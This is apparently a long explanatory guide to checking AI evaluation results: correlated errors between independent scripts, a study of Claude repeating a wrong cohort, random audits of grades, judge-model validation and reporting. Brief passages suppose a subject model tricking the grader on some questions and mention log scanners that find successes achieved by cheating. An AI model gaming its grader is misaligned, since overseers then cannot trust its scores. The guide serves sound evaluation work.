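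| Programs in the vote | Share of ideal gain, three programs | Share of ideal gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the largest difference. The best pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the ideal gain with three programs and 0.69 with five, but no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone. An evaluation team can still benefit from a weaker second model because the team investigates disagreements instead of letting the programs vote, but it will have to sort out more mistakes in the second program.

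Failures overlapped more on boundary values and other unusual inputs, where graders often go wrong too. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they used the same kind of shortcut.

None of the twelve models was among the largest frontier systems of its time. The failures of stronger models in the study overlapped less with those of other models, so combining different models may work better today. However, repeated programs from a single strong model still failed on much the same inputs. The contest problems also had precise specifications and one correct behaviour. Nogueira and colleagues regard this as making independent failures more likely, because ambiguous requirements are another cause of shared failures.

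### The same wrong cohort in seven runs

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, September 2026) gives an example of such an overlap in an analysis script. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. They compared Claude's work with a published analysis of the same data, whose code Claude did not receive.

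The study had 27 runs, each in a new session. Claude worked in three modes, called Chat, Code and Cowork, which give it increasing freedom to act on its own. In each mode it did each of three tasks three times. For the first task it only proposed research questions. For the second it received short definitions of three outcomes, wrote an analysis plan and carried it out. For the third it received a detailed plan that the researchers had drafted from the published methods.

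In the second task, all six Chat and Code runs selected 5,794 eyes for the first outcome, the time until a patient's vision reached at least 70 letters on an eye chart. The published analysis included 5,978. The runs' programs all used a strict inequality where the published code included the boundary value, which excluded the same 184 eyes each time. One of the three Cowork runs also selected 5,794 eyes.

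Seven of the nine runs therefore had the wrong cohort. In 22 of the 36 possible pairs of runs, the two runs agree on the number of eyes, and in 21 of those 22 the number is wrong. When the researchers asked Claude in separate sessions what it remembered of the published study, it gave the correct number, 5,978, but its code still produced 5,794.

The main results did not reveal the missing eyes. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 to 2.04 years whether or not a run had the right cohort. The hazard ratio, which measures how strongly initial vision affected the rate of reaching 70 letters, differed for a harmless reason. Five runs reported 1.075 and the published figure was 1.434, but the first is the effect of one extra letter and the second is the effect of five (1.075⁵ is about 1.44). Someone who compared only the final results would have investigated this difference in units and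 overlooked the missing eyes.

The detailed plan in the third task mostly fixed this error. Of the eight runs that finished, seven had 5,978 eyes and one had 5,809. But a new error appeared. The plan included an instruction, with a reason, to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model, yet Claude included it in every run that used the data structure the plan described. In some runs this lowered the hazard ratio to about 1.26. Wu and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions to do something more reliably than instructions to leave something out. In the document example, the rule that the harness must not rerun a crashed question is an instruction of the second kind, so it deserves its own test.

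The published analysis also had faults. Its model assumes that each variable's effect stays proportionally constant over time, but Wu and colleagues found that several variables violated this assumption. The published code ignored the grouping of data by patient, much as the textbook interval ignores that five questions share a document. Claude's programs also ignored the grouping and did not check the assumption, so a perfect match with the published numbers would have lent support to a flawed analysis. When the researchers later asked Claude explicitly to run diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

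This was a small study of one dataset and one model, which is no longer Anthropic's newest, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere. It does show that fresh sessions can repeat the same mistake many times.

### What agreement is worth

The value of a match depends mainly on how often the second program repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose that the first script is wrong with probability 0.2, and that the second agrees with a right result 90% of the time. Let *s* be the probability that the second script produces the same wrong number when the first is wrong. If the two agree, the probability that both are wrong is

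P(wrong, given agreement) = 0.2 × *s* / (0.2 × *s* + 0.8 × 0.9)

| Second script repeats a wrong number (*s*) | How often the scripts agree | Chance of error if they agree | Chance that the first is wrong if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.4% | 0.6% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 2.7% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 12.2% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

With *s* at 2%, agreement reduces the chance of error from 20% to 0.6%. At 50%, it reduces the chance only to 12.2%. At 90%, the second script agrees with wrong results as often as with right ones, so a match provides no information. The scripts also agree more often as *s* rises, so frequent agreement is not a sign that the method is working well.

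These probabilities are illustrative, but both 2% and 50% are plausible. Two scripts with unrelated mistakes will rarely print the same wrong score, because many wrong scores are possible. Two scripts from one model are more likely to agree on a wrong result. In the second task of the clinical-data study, if one run had the wrong cohort, six of the other eight runs (75%) had the same wrong cohort.

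The last column shows that a disagreement doesn't prove the first script wrong. Even with *s* at 2%, the first script is right in 29% of disagreements, so the team should use the specification to settle each one before changing any code.

### Choosing a more independent second author

Running the same prompt again takes the least effort and offers the least protection. It can catch mistakes that vary from run to run, as most errors did in *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test of agents that reuse neuroscience data. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also reports that data analyses differed between runs with identical settings, and recommends running the same task many times. But a rerun is unlikely to catch a mistake that the model tends to repeat, like the strict inequality. Rewording the prompt adds hardly any protection, judging by the figures from Nogueira and colleagues.

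Using a different programming language helped a little more in that study, and it can be useful when the defaults differ. In R, for example, the mean of a column with missing values is itself missing unless the programmer tells R to skip them. An R script without that option would have printed "NA" where the pandas script printed 68.4%. But the language made little difference to the mistake about circles, because that mistake was in the geometry.

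Using a different model for the second derivation has the best measured support, although different models' failures still overlap considerably. Models also make different choices when a question can be interpreted in several ways. In the stock-market experiment, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured market efficiency with one type of statistic, while all of the agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 used another. To measure trading volume, 34 of 35 Codex agents counted shares, compared with 60 of 150 Claude agents. A second model can therefore reveal that a specification is ambiguous when repeated runs of the first model would all interpret it the same way. As in code review, a model from another developer is the safer choice, but the studies do not separate the effect of changing developer from the effect of changing model.

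Using a different method should help too, though none of these studies tested it directly. In the document example, the second program could count the answers marked "correct" and divide by the 600 in the specification instead of averaging a column, so missing values couldn't change the result. For the interval, one program could use the clustered formula and the other could resample whole documents. The team should name the method it wants, since asking for an unconventional solution made little difference on the contest problems. Knight and Leveson draw a similar lesson from hardware, where designers identify failures that separate designs are likely to share and deliberately change the designs to avoid them, instead of hoping the designs will differ.

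A person has knowledge and habits that a model may lack. Gao and Xiao based their experiment with 150 Claude agents on an earlier study in which human teams analyzed market data. In that study, 58% of the teams estimated change in a way that none of the agents chose, although the wording of the agents' instructions may have contributed to this. But people can make the same mistakes as each other, as the 1986 experiment showed, and none of these studies measured how often a person and a model make the same mistake. For 600 questions, a person can at least count the groups in a spreadsheet and check the score without writing a program.

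All of these choices leave both authors with the same specification. A colleague who knows the purpose of the evaluation can restate the rules in new words for the second author to work from. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which mathematically comparing two independent formal specifications exposed faults before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications in three different languages, so they could easily contain the same misunderstanding. How much a restatement reduces shared mistakes is unknown. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect the common specification as a source of shared errors, but its author knows of no published study that tests this.

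A restatement would probably have helped with the strict inequality, since a detailed plan mostly removed that error. It would have been less useful for the circles, where the original wording was clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. Simulated data with a known answer can catch such mistakes even when both programs contain them, provided the simulator doesn't.

For the document example, it is reasonable to have a model from another developer write the second program in R. That model works from a colleague's restatement of the rules, and its program counts correct answers instead of averaging grades. Both programs will still read the same saved replies and reference answers. If the task file gives the wrong net debt for document 17, both will mark a correct reply as wrong, and only somebody who opens the annual report will notice.

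## Auditing a random sample of graded results

Reading 120 annual reports to check all 600 grades would take weeks, but a person can check a random sample and estimate how many of the 600 are wrong. Because the sample comes from the real replies, the estimate includes errors from any cause, even faults that nobody thought to look for in tests or code review. A wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question and an unreadable format all show up as grades that a careful person disagrees with.

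*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) describes a scoring error that is obvious to anyone who reads the reply. A question in MMAD, an industrial inspection benchmark, is whether a pictured part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". One model replied, "The object is a nail." The official scorer found no option letter, picked the option with the most similar spelling, which was "Yes", and marked the reply correct. A human reader checked 110 replies without a clear letter and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but the scorer had marked 72% correct.

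### Drawing and checking the sample

For the document example, the audit has five steps:

1. The team writes down the question and the sample size before anyone reads the replies. Here the question is how many of the 600 grades differ from the grade that a person would give after reading the document and the rules.
2. A short script draws the sample from the 600 questions in the task file. The results table is a worse source, because it may have lost the crashed runs.
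3. The checker receives the document, the question, the rules and the full reply, but not the grade. The reference answer also stays hidden until the checker has found the figure in the document, since it is easy to confirm a number that is already on the page.
4. A second person independently checks part of the sample, say 30 of 120 items.
5. A rule written in advance settles disagreements. For example, both checkers note the page they relied on and look again, and if they still disagree, the author of the specification decides without seeing the grade.

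The drawing itself takes three lines:

```python
rng = random.Random(20261205)
sample = rng.sample(passes, 60) + rng.sample(fails, 60)
rng.shuffle(sample)
```

The number in the first line is the seed, which lets anyone repeat the draw if both lists are in a fixed order. The team should choose it before the grades exist, or somebody could keep trying seeds until the sample looked clean. Shuffling keeps the checkers from guessing an item's grade from its position.

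Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) did a similar audit in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*. Their study of how chat assistants retrieve old messages relied on 877 automated grading decisions. Two people independently reviewed a shuffled packet of 125, which combined a random sample of 100 with cases that were unresolved or especially important to the results. Neither knew why an item was in the packet. They then discussed the 22 items they disagreed on, still without seeing the automated grades.

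After excluding one case without a definite grade, the settled human grades matched the automated ones in 92 of 99 cases in the random sample. The error rate was 7.1%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 14%. The human graders were stricter in six of the seven mismatches. Across the whole packet, five disagreements came from a single question, where the assistant had said it found nothing relevant and then given general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The automated grader read the rules literally and accepted this, but the human graders rejected it.

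### How many items to check

Suppose a share *p* of all grades is wrong. The probability that *n* randomly chosen grades are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the checkers find no errors, the 95% upper limit for *p* is the value at which such a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a random sample of *n* graded results contains no grading errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A sample of 60 with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to 4.9%, and a sample of 300 with a rate of up to 1.0%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small medical trials and warns against calling a treatment harmless because nobody in a small group suffered harm.

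The same reasoning gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For a very large set, it is the smallest *n* for which 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ reaches 0.95. For a set of 600, the sample can be smaller because the checkers never draw the same item twice.

| Share of wrong grades | Sample from a very large set | Sample from 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 28 |
| 5% | 59 | 56 |
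| 2% | 149 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 235 |

In the last row, 6 of the 600 grades are wrong. A sample of 235 leaves 365 grades unchecked, and the probability that all 6 wrong grades are among them is 365/600 × 364/599 × … × 360/595, or just under 5%.

A single error in the sample is easy to misinterpret. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a guide to disease monitoring, points out that a sample with no positives supports the claim that the rate is below the chosen threshold, but a single positive doesn't show that the rate is above it. For example, one error in 235 items suggests a rate of about 0.4%, well below 1%.

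If errors are common, the aim is to estimate the error rate rather than to find a single error. Estimating a rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 items from a very large set, or about 113 from a set of 600. Checking 120 items at five minutes each takes ten hours.

Checking all five questions for each opened document saves time, but the sample then gives less information per item. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes the same trade-off for farm visits. If grading errors on the same document have a correlation of 0.2, 120 items from 24 documents give only as much information as 67 items drawn separately.

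### An audit of 390 passes and 210 fails

In the example, the grader passed 390 answers and failed 210, including the 30 crashed runs. The team takes a *stratified* sample, meaning it draws separately from each group, and checks 60 passes and 60 fails. Suppose the checkers find 3 false passes and 12 false fails.

| Grade | Answers | Checked | Wrong grades | Estimated number truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
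| Pass | 390 | 60 | 3 (5%) | 390 × 0.95 = 370.5 |
| Fail | 210 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 210 × 0.20 = 42 |
| Total | 600 | 120 | 15 | 412.5 |

The corrected score is 412.5/600, or 68.75%. Its closeness to the 68.4% from the script that dropped crashed runs is a coincidence.

Another random sample would have given a somewhat different figure. For each group, let *N* be the number of answers, *n* the number checked and *e* the share of wrong grades. The standard error from the audit is

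SE² = sum over both groups of (*N*/600)² × *e*(1 − *e*)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*)

The last factor reduces the error because the team has already checked a good part of each group. The passes contribute 0.00028 and the fails 0.00023, so the standard error is √0.00052, or about 2.3 points. The 95% interval runs from 64.3% to 73.2%, which includes the original 65.0%, so the audit shows that the grader makes mistakes but doesn't firmly establish that the score is too low. To generalise to other documents, the team would also need to account for the sampling error from clustered questions.

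Correcting only the 15 errors in the sample would give 399 correct answers (390 − 3 + 12) and a score of 66.5%. That score has no clear meaning, because the same kinds of errors remain in the 480 unchecked answers.

The causes of the errors determine what the team can repair. Suppose five of the false fails came from replies that put the word "Answer:" in bold, so that asterisks separated it from the number. The author model can fix the grading script, and regrading all 600 replies will remove every error of this kind. Suppose the other seven came from wrong reference answers. Seven among the 60 sampled fails means there are probably about 25 among all 210, and the team can find the rest only by reading more documents. The three false passes may have occurred because the subject model and the person who prepared the reference answers both copied last year's figure. Comparing the replies with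 the task file could not have revealed that.

Once the team has repaired the grader, the old error rates no longer apply. The team needs a fresh sample to estimate the new ones, because the repaired grader will do well on the errors that prompted the repair.

### Why errors seldom cancel

Grading mistakes in both directions cancel out only if the number of false passes equals the number of false fails, and equal error rates usually produce unequal numbers. If 5% of the grades were wrong among both the 390 passes and the 210 fails, there would be 19.5 false passes and 10.5 false fails, and the true score would be 63.5% instead of the measured 65.0%.

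A grader can have nearly equal error rates on correct and wrong answers and still produce a biased score. By the audit's estimates, this grader rejected 42 of 412.5 correct answers (10.2%) and accepted 19.5 of 187.5 wrong ones (10.4%). The score is 3.75 points too low because there are more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors like these generally pull high scores down and low scores up. With equal rates, the two kinds of error cancel only if exactly half of the answers are correct.

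The same grader can also have different error rates on two models. The competing model with 402 correct answers appeared to beat the subject model by two points. Suppose it never writes "Answer:" in bold, and an audit finds 3 false passes among 60 passes but only 2 false fails among 60 fails. Its corrected score is (402 × 0.95 + 198 × 2/60)/600, or 64.75%, which is 4 points behind the subject model. The two audits give this difference a standard error of about 2.9 points, so they show that the competitor's two-point lead was unreliable but don't prove that the order has reversed. Auditing only one model and applying its error rates to both would have hidden the problem.

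A real grader's error can differ between models by more than this. On PMC-VQA, a test about medical images, Hasan and Lwowski compared the official scorer with simply reading the option letter, on the same replies. The official scorer raised Pixtral-12B's measured accuracy by about 7.5 points and lowered Llama-3.2-11B's by 19.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates can make the comparison between them worse. The study used exam questions with known answers, so both models' true scores were known. On biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades from two judge models put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. After this correction, Gemma was 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, and the 95% intervals excluded zero.

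The judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's, so error rates shared between the models fit neither one. With separate human labels for each model, the best method put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points. On mathematics the two models were almost equal, yet the raw grades still put Gemma about 4 points behind. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when those rates are high.

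### Checking some items more often

A team may want to check some results more closely than others. Surprising results are good candidates, such as a very hard question the subject model got right or an easy one every model failed. Long transcripts are too, because they give the grader more chances to pick up the wrong number. Rare categories need extra checks because a random sample may contain none of them. In the example, only 5 answers were graded as declined and 7 as unreadable, so the team can check all 12.

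Such oversampling is harmless if every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the calculation corrects for differences in that chance. Each checked item gets a *weight* of 1 divided by its chance of selection. In the stratified audit, a checked pass represents 390/60, or 6.5, answers and a checked fail represents 3.5.

Suppose 30 of the 390 passes have unusually long replies. The team checks all 30, each with a weight of 1, and a random 30 of the other 360, each with a weight of 12. It finds six false passes among the long replies and one among the others. The weighted estimate is 6 × 1 + 1 × 12 = 18 false passes, or 4.6% of the 390. Without weights, 7 false passes in 60 checks would suggest a rate of 11.7%. Large weights make the estimate sensitive to single errors. A second false pass among the ordinary replies would have raised it from 18 to 30.

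Extra checks are most useful where the grader is least reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 items in two equal groups. The judge model's ratings explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 30% in the other. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the best split needs 94 human reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, while a poorly chosen split needs 195. Compared with sampling everything at the same rate, the best split saves at most 12.9% in the cases Kim examined, so a team that doesn't know where its grader is weak loses little by sampling evenly.

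### Validating a judge model

If the team added questions such as "Why did net debt rise?", it would probably need a judge model, and people would have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts in the same way.

A single agreement percentage summarizes that check poorly. If 65% of the answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 65% of the time. Reporting the rates of false passes and false fails separately reveals this problem. An average can also hide weak areas. Kim cites a study of conversational empathy in which chance-corrected agreement between experts and a judge model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

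Human graders also disagree with one another, so many teams compare the judge's rate of agreement with people to the rate of agreement between people. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark based on detective cases, five people marked a set of test answers and agreed with one another 88.6% of the time. The best of five versions of the automated grader agreed with them 87.4% of the time. But the researchers wrote those answers themselves, and real models may fail in ways they didn't imagine. Auditing the models' actual replies avoids this problem.

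*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, decided in advance that a judge had to agree with the majority of four expert planners at least as well as the planners agreed with one another, and had to identify failures reliably. On 190 verdicts, the chosen judge reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.54, compared with 0.43 between planners. *MA-Bench* then froze the judge before grading began and repeated every result with a second judge from another provider. The agreement standard is slightly easier to meet than it sounds, because a majority is more consistent than one expert and therefore easier to agree with.

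Answers used to improve a judge's instructions can't also be used to measure how well it grades. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) therefore divided its human-graded work into one set for tuning the automated grader and another for testing it. The judge needs to be checked again after any change to its model or prompt. Anthropic suggests letting a judge return "Unknown" when it lacks information. People can then grade every answer marked "Unknown" and a sample of the rest.

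### Combining many judge grades with a few human ones

Once the judge has passed its check, teams often discard the human labels and report the judge's raw score. Several recent papers recommend using the labels to correct that score. The best-known method, *prediction-powered inference*, takes the judge's average score over many answers and subtracts its average error on a human-labeled random sample. The stratified audit works on the same principle.

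Suppose the subject model writes 600 explanations, the judge grades them all, and people also grade a random 100. Of those 100, both the judge and the people pass 62, only the judge passes 10, only the people pass 4, and both fail 24. The judge therefore passes 72 and the people pass 66, so the judge's pass rate is 6 points too high. The judge passes 70% of the other 500 explanations, and subtracting 6 points gives a corrected score of 64%.

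An improved version, called PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample)

This is ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ = 1, and it doesn't use the judge's grades when λ = 0. The best λ depends on how well the judge predicts the human grades. Here it is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 66 + 0.6 × (70 − 72), or 64.8%.

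An older method from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers it passes (62/66, or 0.939), and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers it fails (24/34, or 0.706):

estimate = (judge's average + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

That gives 0.406/0.645, or 62.9%.

| Method | Estimated score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
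| Judge alone | 70.0% | 2.0 points, ignoring the judge's bias |
| People alone, 100 answers | 66.0% | 4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 64.0% | 4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 64.8% | 3.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 62.9% | 6.2 points |

These standard errors apply to the model's accuracy on further questions of the same kind, and they assume the answers are independent. Using the judge alone gives the smallest standard error, but the estimate is biased. When Lee and colleagues simulated a similar judge, intervals around its raw score almost never contained the true accuracy.

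The corrections usually rank as they do in the table. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and that for yes-or-no grades PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible. Their proofs assume that the answers people labelled were chosen at random.

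Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator when the human labels come from an older or different set of answers. It remains valid if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The results on biology questions show that this condition can fail badly when the answers come from another model. A team that can label a random sample of the answers it wants to score doesn't need this assumption.

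A judge model doesn't always reduce the human labeling needed. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one based on the human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction could help, even with unlimited judge grades. PPI++ is safer in this respect because it can reduce λ and fall back on the human labels.

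Kim gives a formula for planning sample size with a related estimator. If the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 judge ratings are as precise as 200 human reviews alone. Matching that precision takes at least 60 human reviews, however many judge ratings are added, because the judge's ratings don't explain the other 30% of the variation. The 70% figure has to come from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the sample will be too small.

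The method needs an extra step when a score combines several judgments. For example, a search system's score for one query may depend on ten documents that people label separately. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to such cases.

### What a sample can miss

All these corrections treat the human grade as the truth, but checkers make mistakes. In the audit by Knight and colleagues, the two checkers initially agreed on 89 of the 96 random items that both felt able to grade. If checkers misjudge 2% of items, they will report two or three errors in a sample of 120 even when the grader is perfect. Rechecking every reported error removes most of these false alarms but doesn't find the errors they missed. If the error rate is 1%, a checker who notices only four in five errors needs 373 items to have a 95% chance of finding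 at least one, compared with 299 for a checker who notices every error.

A random sample can easily miss rare but serious errors. Suppose the subject model found a way to trick the grader on three of the 600 questions. All three would be among the 390 passes, and a random sample of 60 passes would include none of them about 60% of the time. Searching all the transcripts for signs of cheating is more likely to find them.

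Sampling is a wasteful way to find a fault that affects every item. If the grader reads every amount in thousands as millions, a single test will show it, as will the first few checks. Other faults don't appear in the individual grades. An analysis script that divides by 570 instead of 600 will report the wrong score even when all 600 grades are right.

People short of time tend to read only the cases that look suspicious. This works well for finding faults, but like Transluce's spot checks of its judge, it doesn't give an error rate. In the packet that Knight and colleagues reviewed, the settled human grades differed from 7 of 99 automated grades in the random sample and 7 of 21 among the specially chosen items. Reading only the second group would have put the error rate at 33%. A team can do both kinds of reading if it keeps the results separate and calculates the error rate only from the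 random sample.

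## Deciding whether a result can be reported, and correcting it later

A score that helps a company decide whether to release a model warrants hand-checking 120 replies and doing further checks, but that is too much work for a chart that one colleague will look at once. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government bodies from nine countries and the European Union set out good practice for evaluators but leave open which steps should come first when money is short. The table gives one reasonable answer.

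| Use of the result | Checks, in order | Finding that stops the work |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory plot | Row counts around each join; number of crashes; three random points traced back to the raw replies | The groups don't add up to 600, or a traced point is wrong |
| Published benchmark score | Specification and expected answers; grader tests and known-score runs; simulation of the interval; code review; second derivation; random audit | A wrong known score, an unexplained difference between the two derivations, or enough grading errors to change the claim |
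| Decision to release a model | All of the above; a search of every transcript; a critique by people who did not build the evaluation | A plausible correction would put the score on the other side of the threshold |

The checks for the plot take about ten minutes. The main danger is that somebody later pastes the plot into a public report, which requires the checks in the second row. Labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, as the network advises, makes this less likely.

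For a published score, the checks that need no real replies come first because they take little effort and no one has yet seen a result that could sway them. The audit comes last because any repair to the grader would make the measured error rates out of date. The team should also stop if it chose the prompt by trying several on the same 600 questions, because the score would then be too high. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes of its kind. It suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest, but adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. In the document example, a final set of 20% would contain only 24 documents. If answers on the same document had a correlation of 0.5, using this smaller set would widen the margin of error from 6.6 to 14.8 points, so it would be better to tune on other documents.

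A release decision usually depends on a threshold. Suppose the 600 questions tested a dangerous ability, and a company would release the model without extra safeguards only if it scored below 70%. The measured score of 65.0% doesn't show that the model is below this threshold. The interval that allows for shared documents reaches 71.6%, and the 30 crashed runs could raise the score to 70.0%. The audit's corrected score was 68.75%, with an interval up to 73.2%.

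The company can then gather more evidence or act as if the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic did the latter in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections. It had not established that the model passed its threshold for helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, but it couldn't rule this out. One team had tested the model and written a report, a second team had independently criticised the report, and both documents went to the executives who made the decision.

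Searching the transcripts is especially important when a low score would be reassuring. For *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts of safety tests and found refusals and faults in the tools, both of which can make a capable model look incapable.

### Why catch rates do not simply multiply

Suppose the tests catch 60% of all errors, the code review 50% and the second derivation 50%. If the three checks work independently, the share of errors that escapes all of them is

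0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

Now suppose a fifth of all errors come from a misread specification, and none of the three checks can find these because they all start from the same misreading. The overall catch rates are still 60%, 50% and 50%, so the checks must be catching 75%, 62.5% and 62.5% of the other errors. The share that escapes is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.228

About 23% of errors remain, more than twice as many as before. A fourth check of the same kind, also with a 50% catch rate, would reduce this only to 21%. A colleague who found half of the misreadings and nothing else would catch only 10% of all errors, but would reduce the remaining share to 13%.

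Planting faults in the code won't reveal the problem, because the person who plants them works from the same reading of the specification. The team would therefore measure catch rates of 75%, 62.5% and 62.5%, multiply the miss rates, and conclude that only 3.5% of errors go undetected.

*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* raises the same concern about Anthropic's alignment tests, whose evaluators came largely from one model family. It also argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify.

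### How Inspect Evals checks its evaluations

Comparing a score with one published by somebody else is one of the few checks that don't depend on the team's own reading of the specification. Inspect Evals, which has grown to more than 120 evaluations, has relied on it heavily. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes running leading models on part of each new evaluation and investigating any result that differs from the reference by more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common, because researchers often don't report settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Some differences are also due to chance. If the 5% means percentage points, a correct implementation with a true accuracy of 60% would still score more than 5 points away from 60% about a quarter of the time on 100 questions.

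Until May 2026, anyone submitting a new evaluation to Inspect Evals had to follow its *Evaluation Checklist*. The checklist required a summary of a code review, a report on whether the evaluation's name, data and scoring were valid, and an analysis of the transcripts for each model tested. Contributors could have agents prepare all three.

They also needed an evaluation report. Inspect Evals' *Make an Evaluation Report* calls for testing three models, if possible from at least two providers, on the whole dataset or as much of it as $5 per model will buy. The report lists each score beside the published one, along with departures from the original method, software versions, run dates and the commands to repeat the work. If the budget covers fewer than 20 questions, the agent has to warn that the sample is too small. That minimum is low because the standard error on 20 questions is 11 points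 at 60% accuracy. A run of that size can reveal a broken harness but not an error of 3.4 points.

Log scanners then use a model to search the transcripts for errors, including refusals and successes achieved by cheating. Inspect Evals considers an error rate of up to 10% good and 5% or less ideal, and recommends checking at least 100 transcripts. Five errors in 100 transcripts are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, so a sample of that size can barely distinguish the two standards. Contributors may also dismiss errors they think the model flagged wrongly, which can only lower the measured rate. The instructions include no step for finding errors the model missed.

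An agent that repairs an evaluation must rate its confidence on each checklist item. If its confidence is high, it makes the change. If medium, it attempts the change and writes down its questions, and if low, it leaves the item for a person. Another agent reviews each proposed change by reading the code without running it, so it can't determine whether the evaluation works. Its comment must end by stating that human review is still necessary.

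Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires a person to review and test all model-written production code before submitting it. Agents may open a proposed change only as a draft, and people must write their own replies to human reviewers. People must still judge whether the questions measure what the evaluation is named for and whether a departure from the original method is acceptable.

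On 8 May 2026 the collection stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that full quality checks on every submission caused too much friction. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and register a link to one exact version. Automated checks confirm that the linked version exists. Claude reviews whether the tasks look runnable and match their description, and whether they pose security risks, but a maintainer can overrule its objections. Most other quality findings inform users without blocking a submission, so a listing is not evidence that anyone has verified the scores.

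The older evaluations remain available, and the nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), only pre-approved contributors may now propose changes to the code. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs that demonstrate it.

### What to record and publish

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the team produced and checked it. For the document example, the record should contain:

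| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Specification | The seven rules, with the date and reason of each amendment |
| Code | The commit hash, which identifies one exact version, and the versions of all libraries |
| Models | Exact versions of the author, reviewer and subject models; for the subject model, also the provider and settings |
| Prompts | The full prompts for the subject model and any judge model |
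| Tests | How many ran, passed and were skipped; planted faults caught; known-score runs; simulated coverage |
| Results | The number of correct, incorrect, declined, unreadable and crashed runs |
| Audit | Sample size and errors in each group, the corrected score with its interval, and the version of the grader |
| Known faults | For instance, an estimated 18 wrong reference answers that nobody has located |

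The prompts for the author model matter only if they contain a decision missing from the specification, and it is better to add that decision to the specification. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* recommends logging the date, reason and likely effect of each design decision.

The team should also keep complete logs, including the judge model's if there is one. It doesn't have to publish all of them, since future models might train on the questions and answers, but it can let reviewers see them on request.

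### When to repeat the checks

Some changes make old checks worthless, while others affect only part of the evaluation.

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| A subject model with a new answer style | Grader tests with its formats; a fresh audit of its replies |
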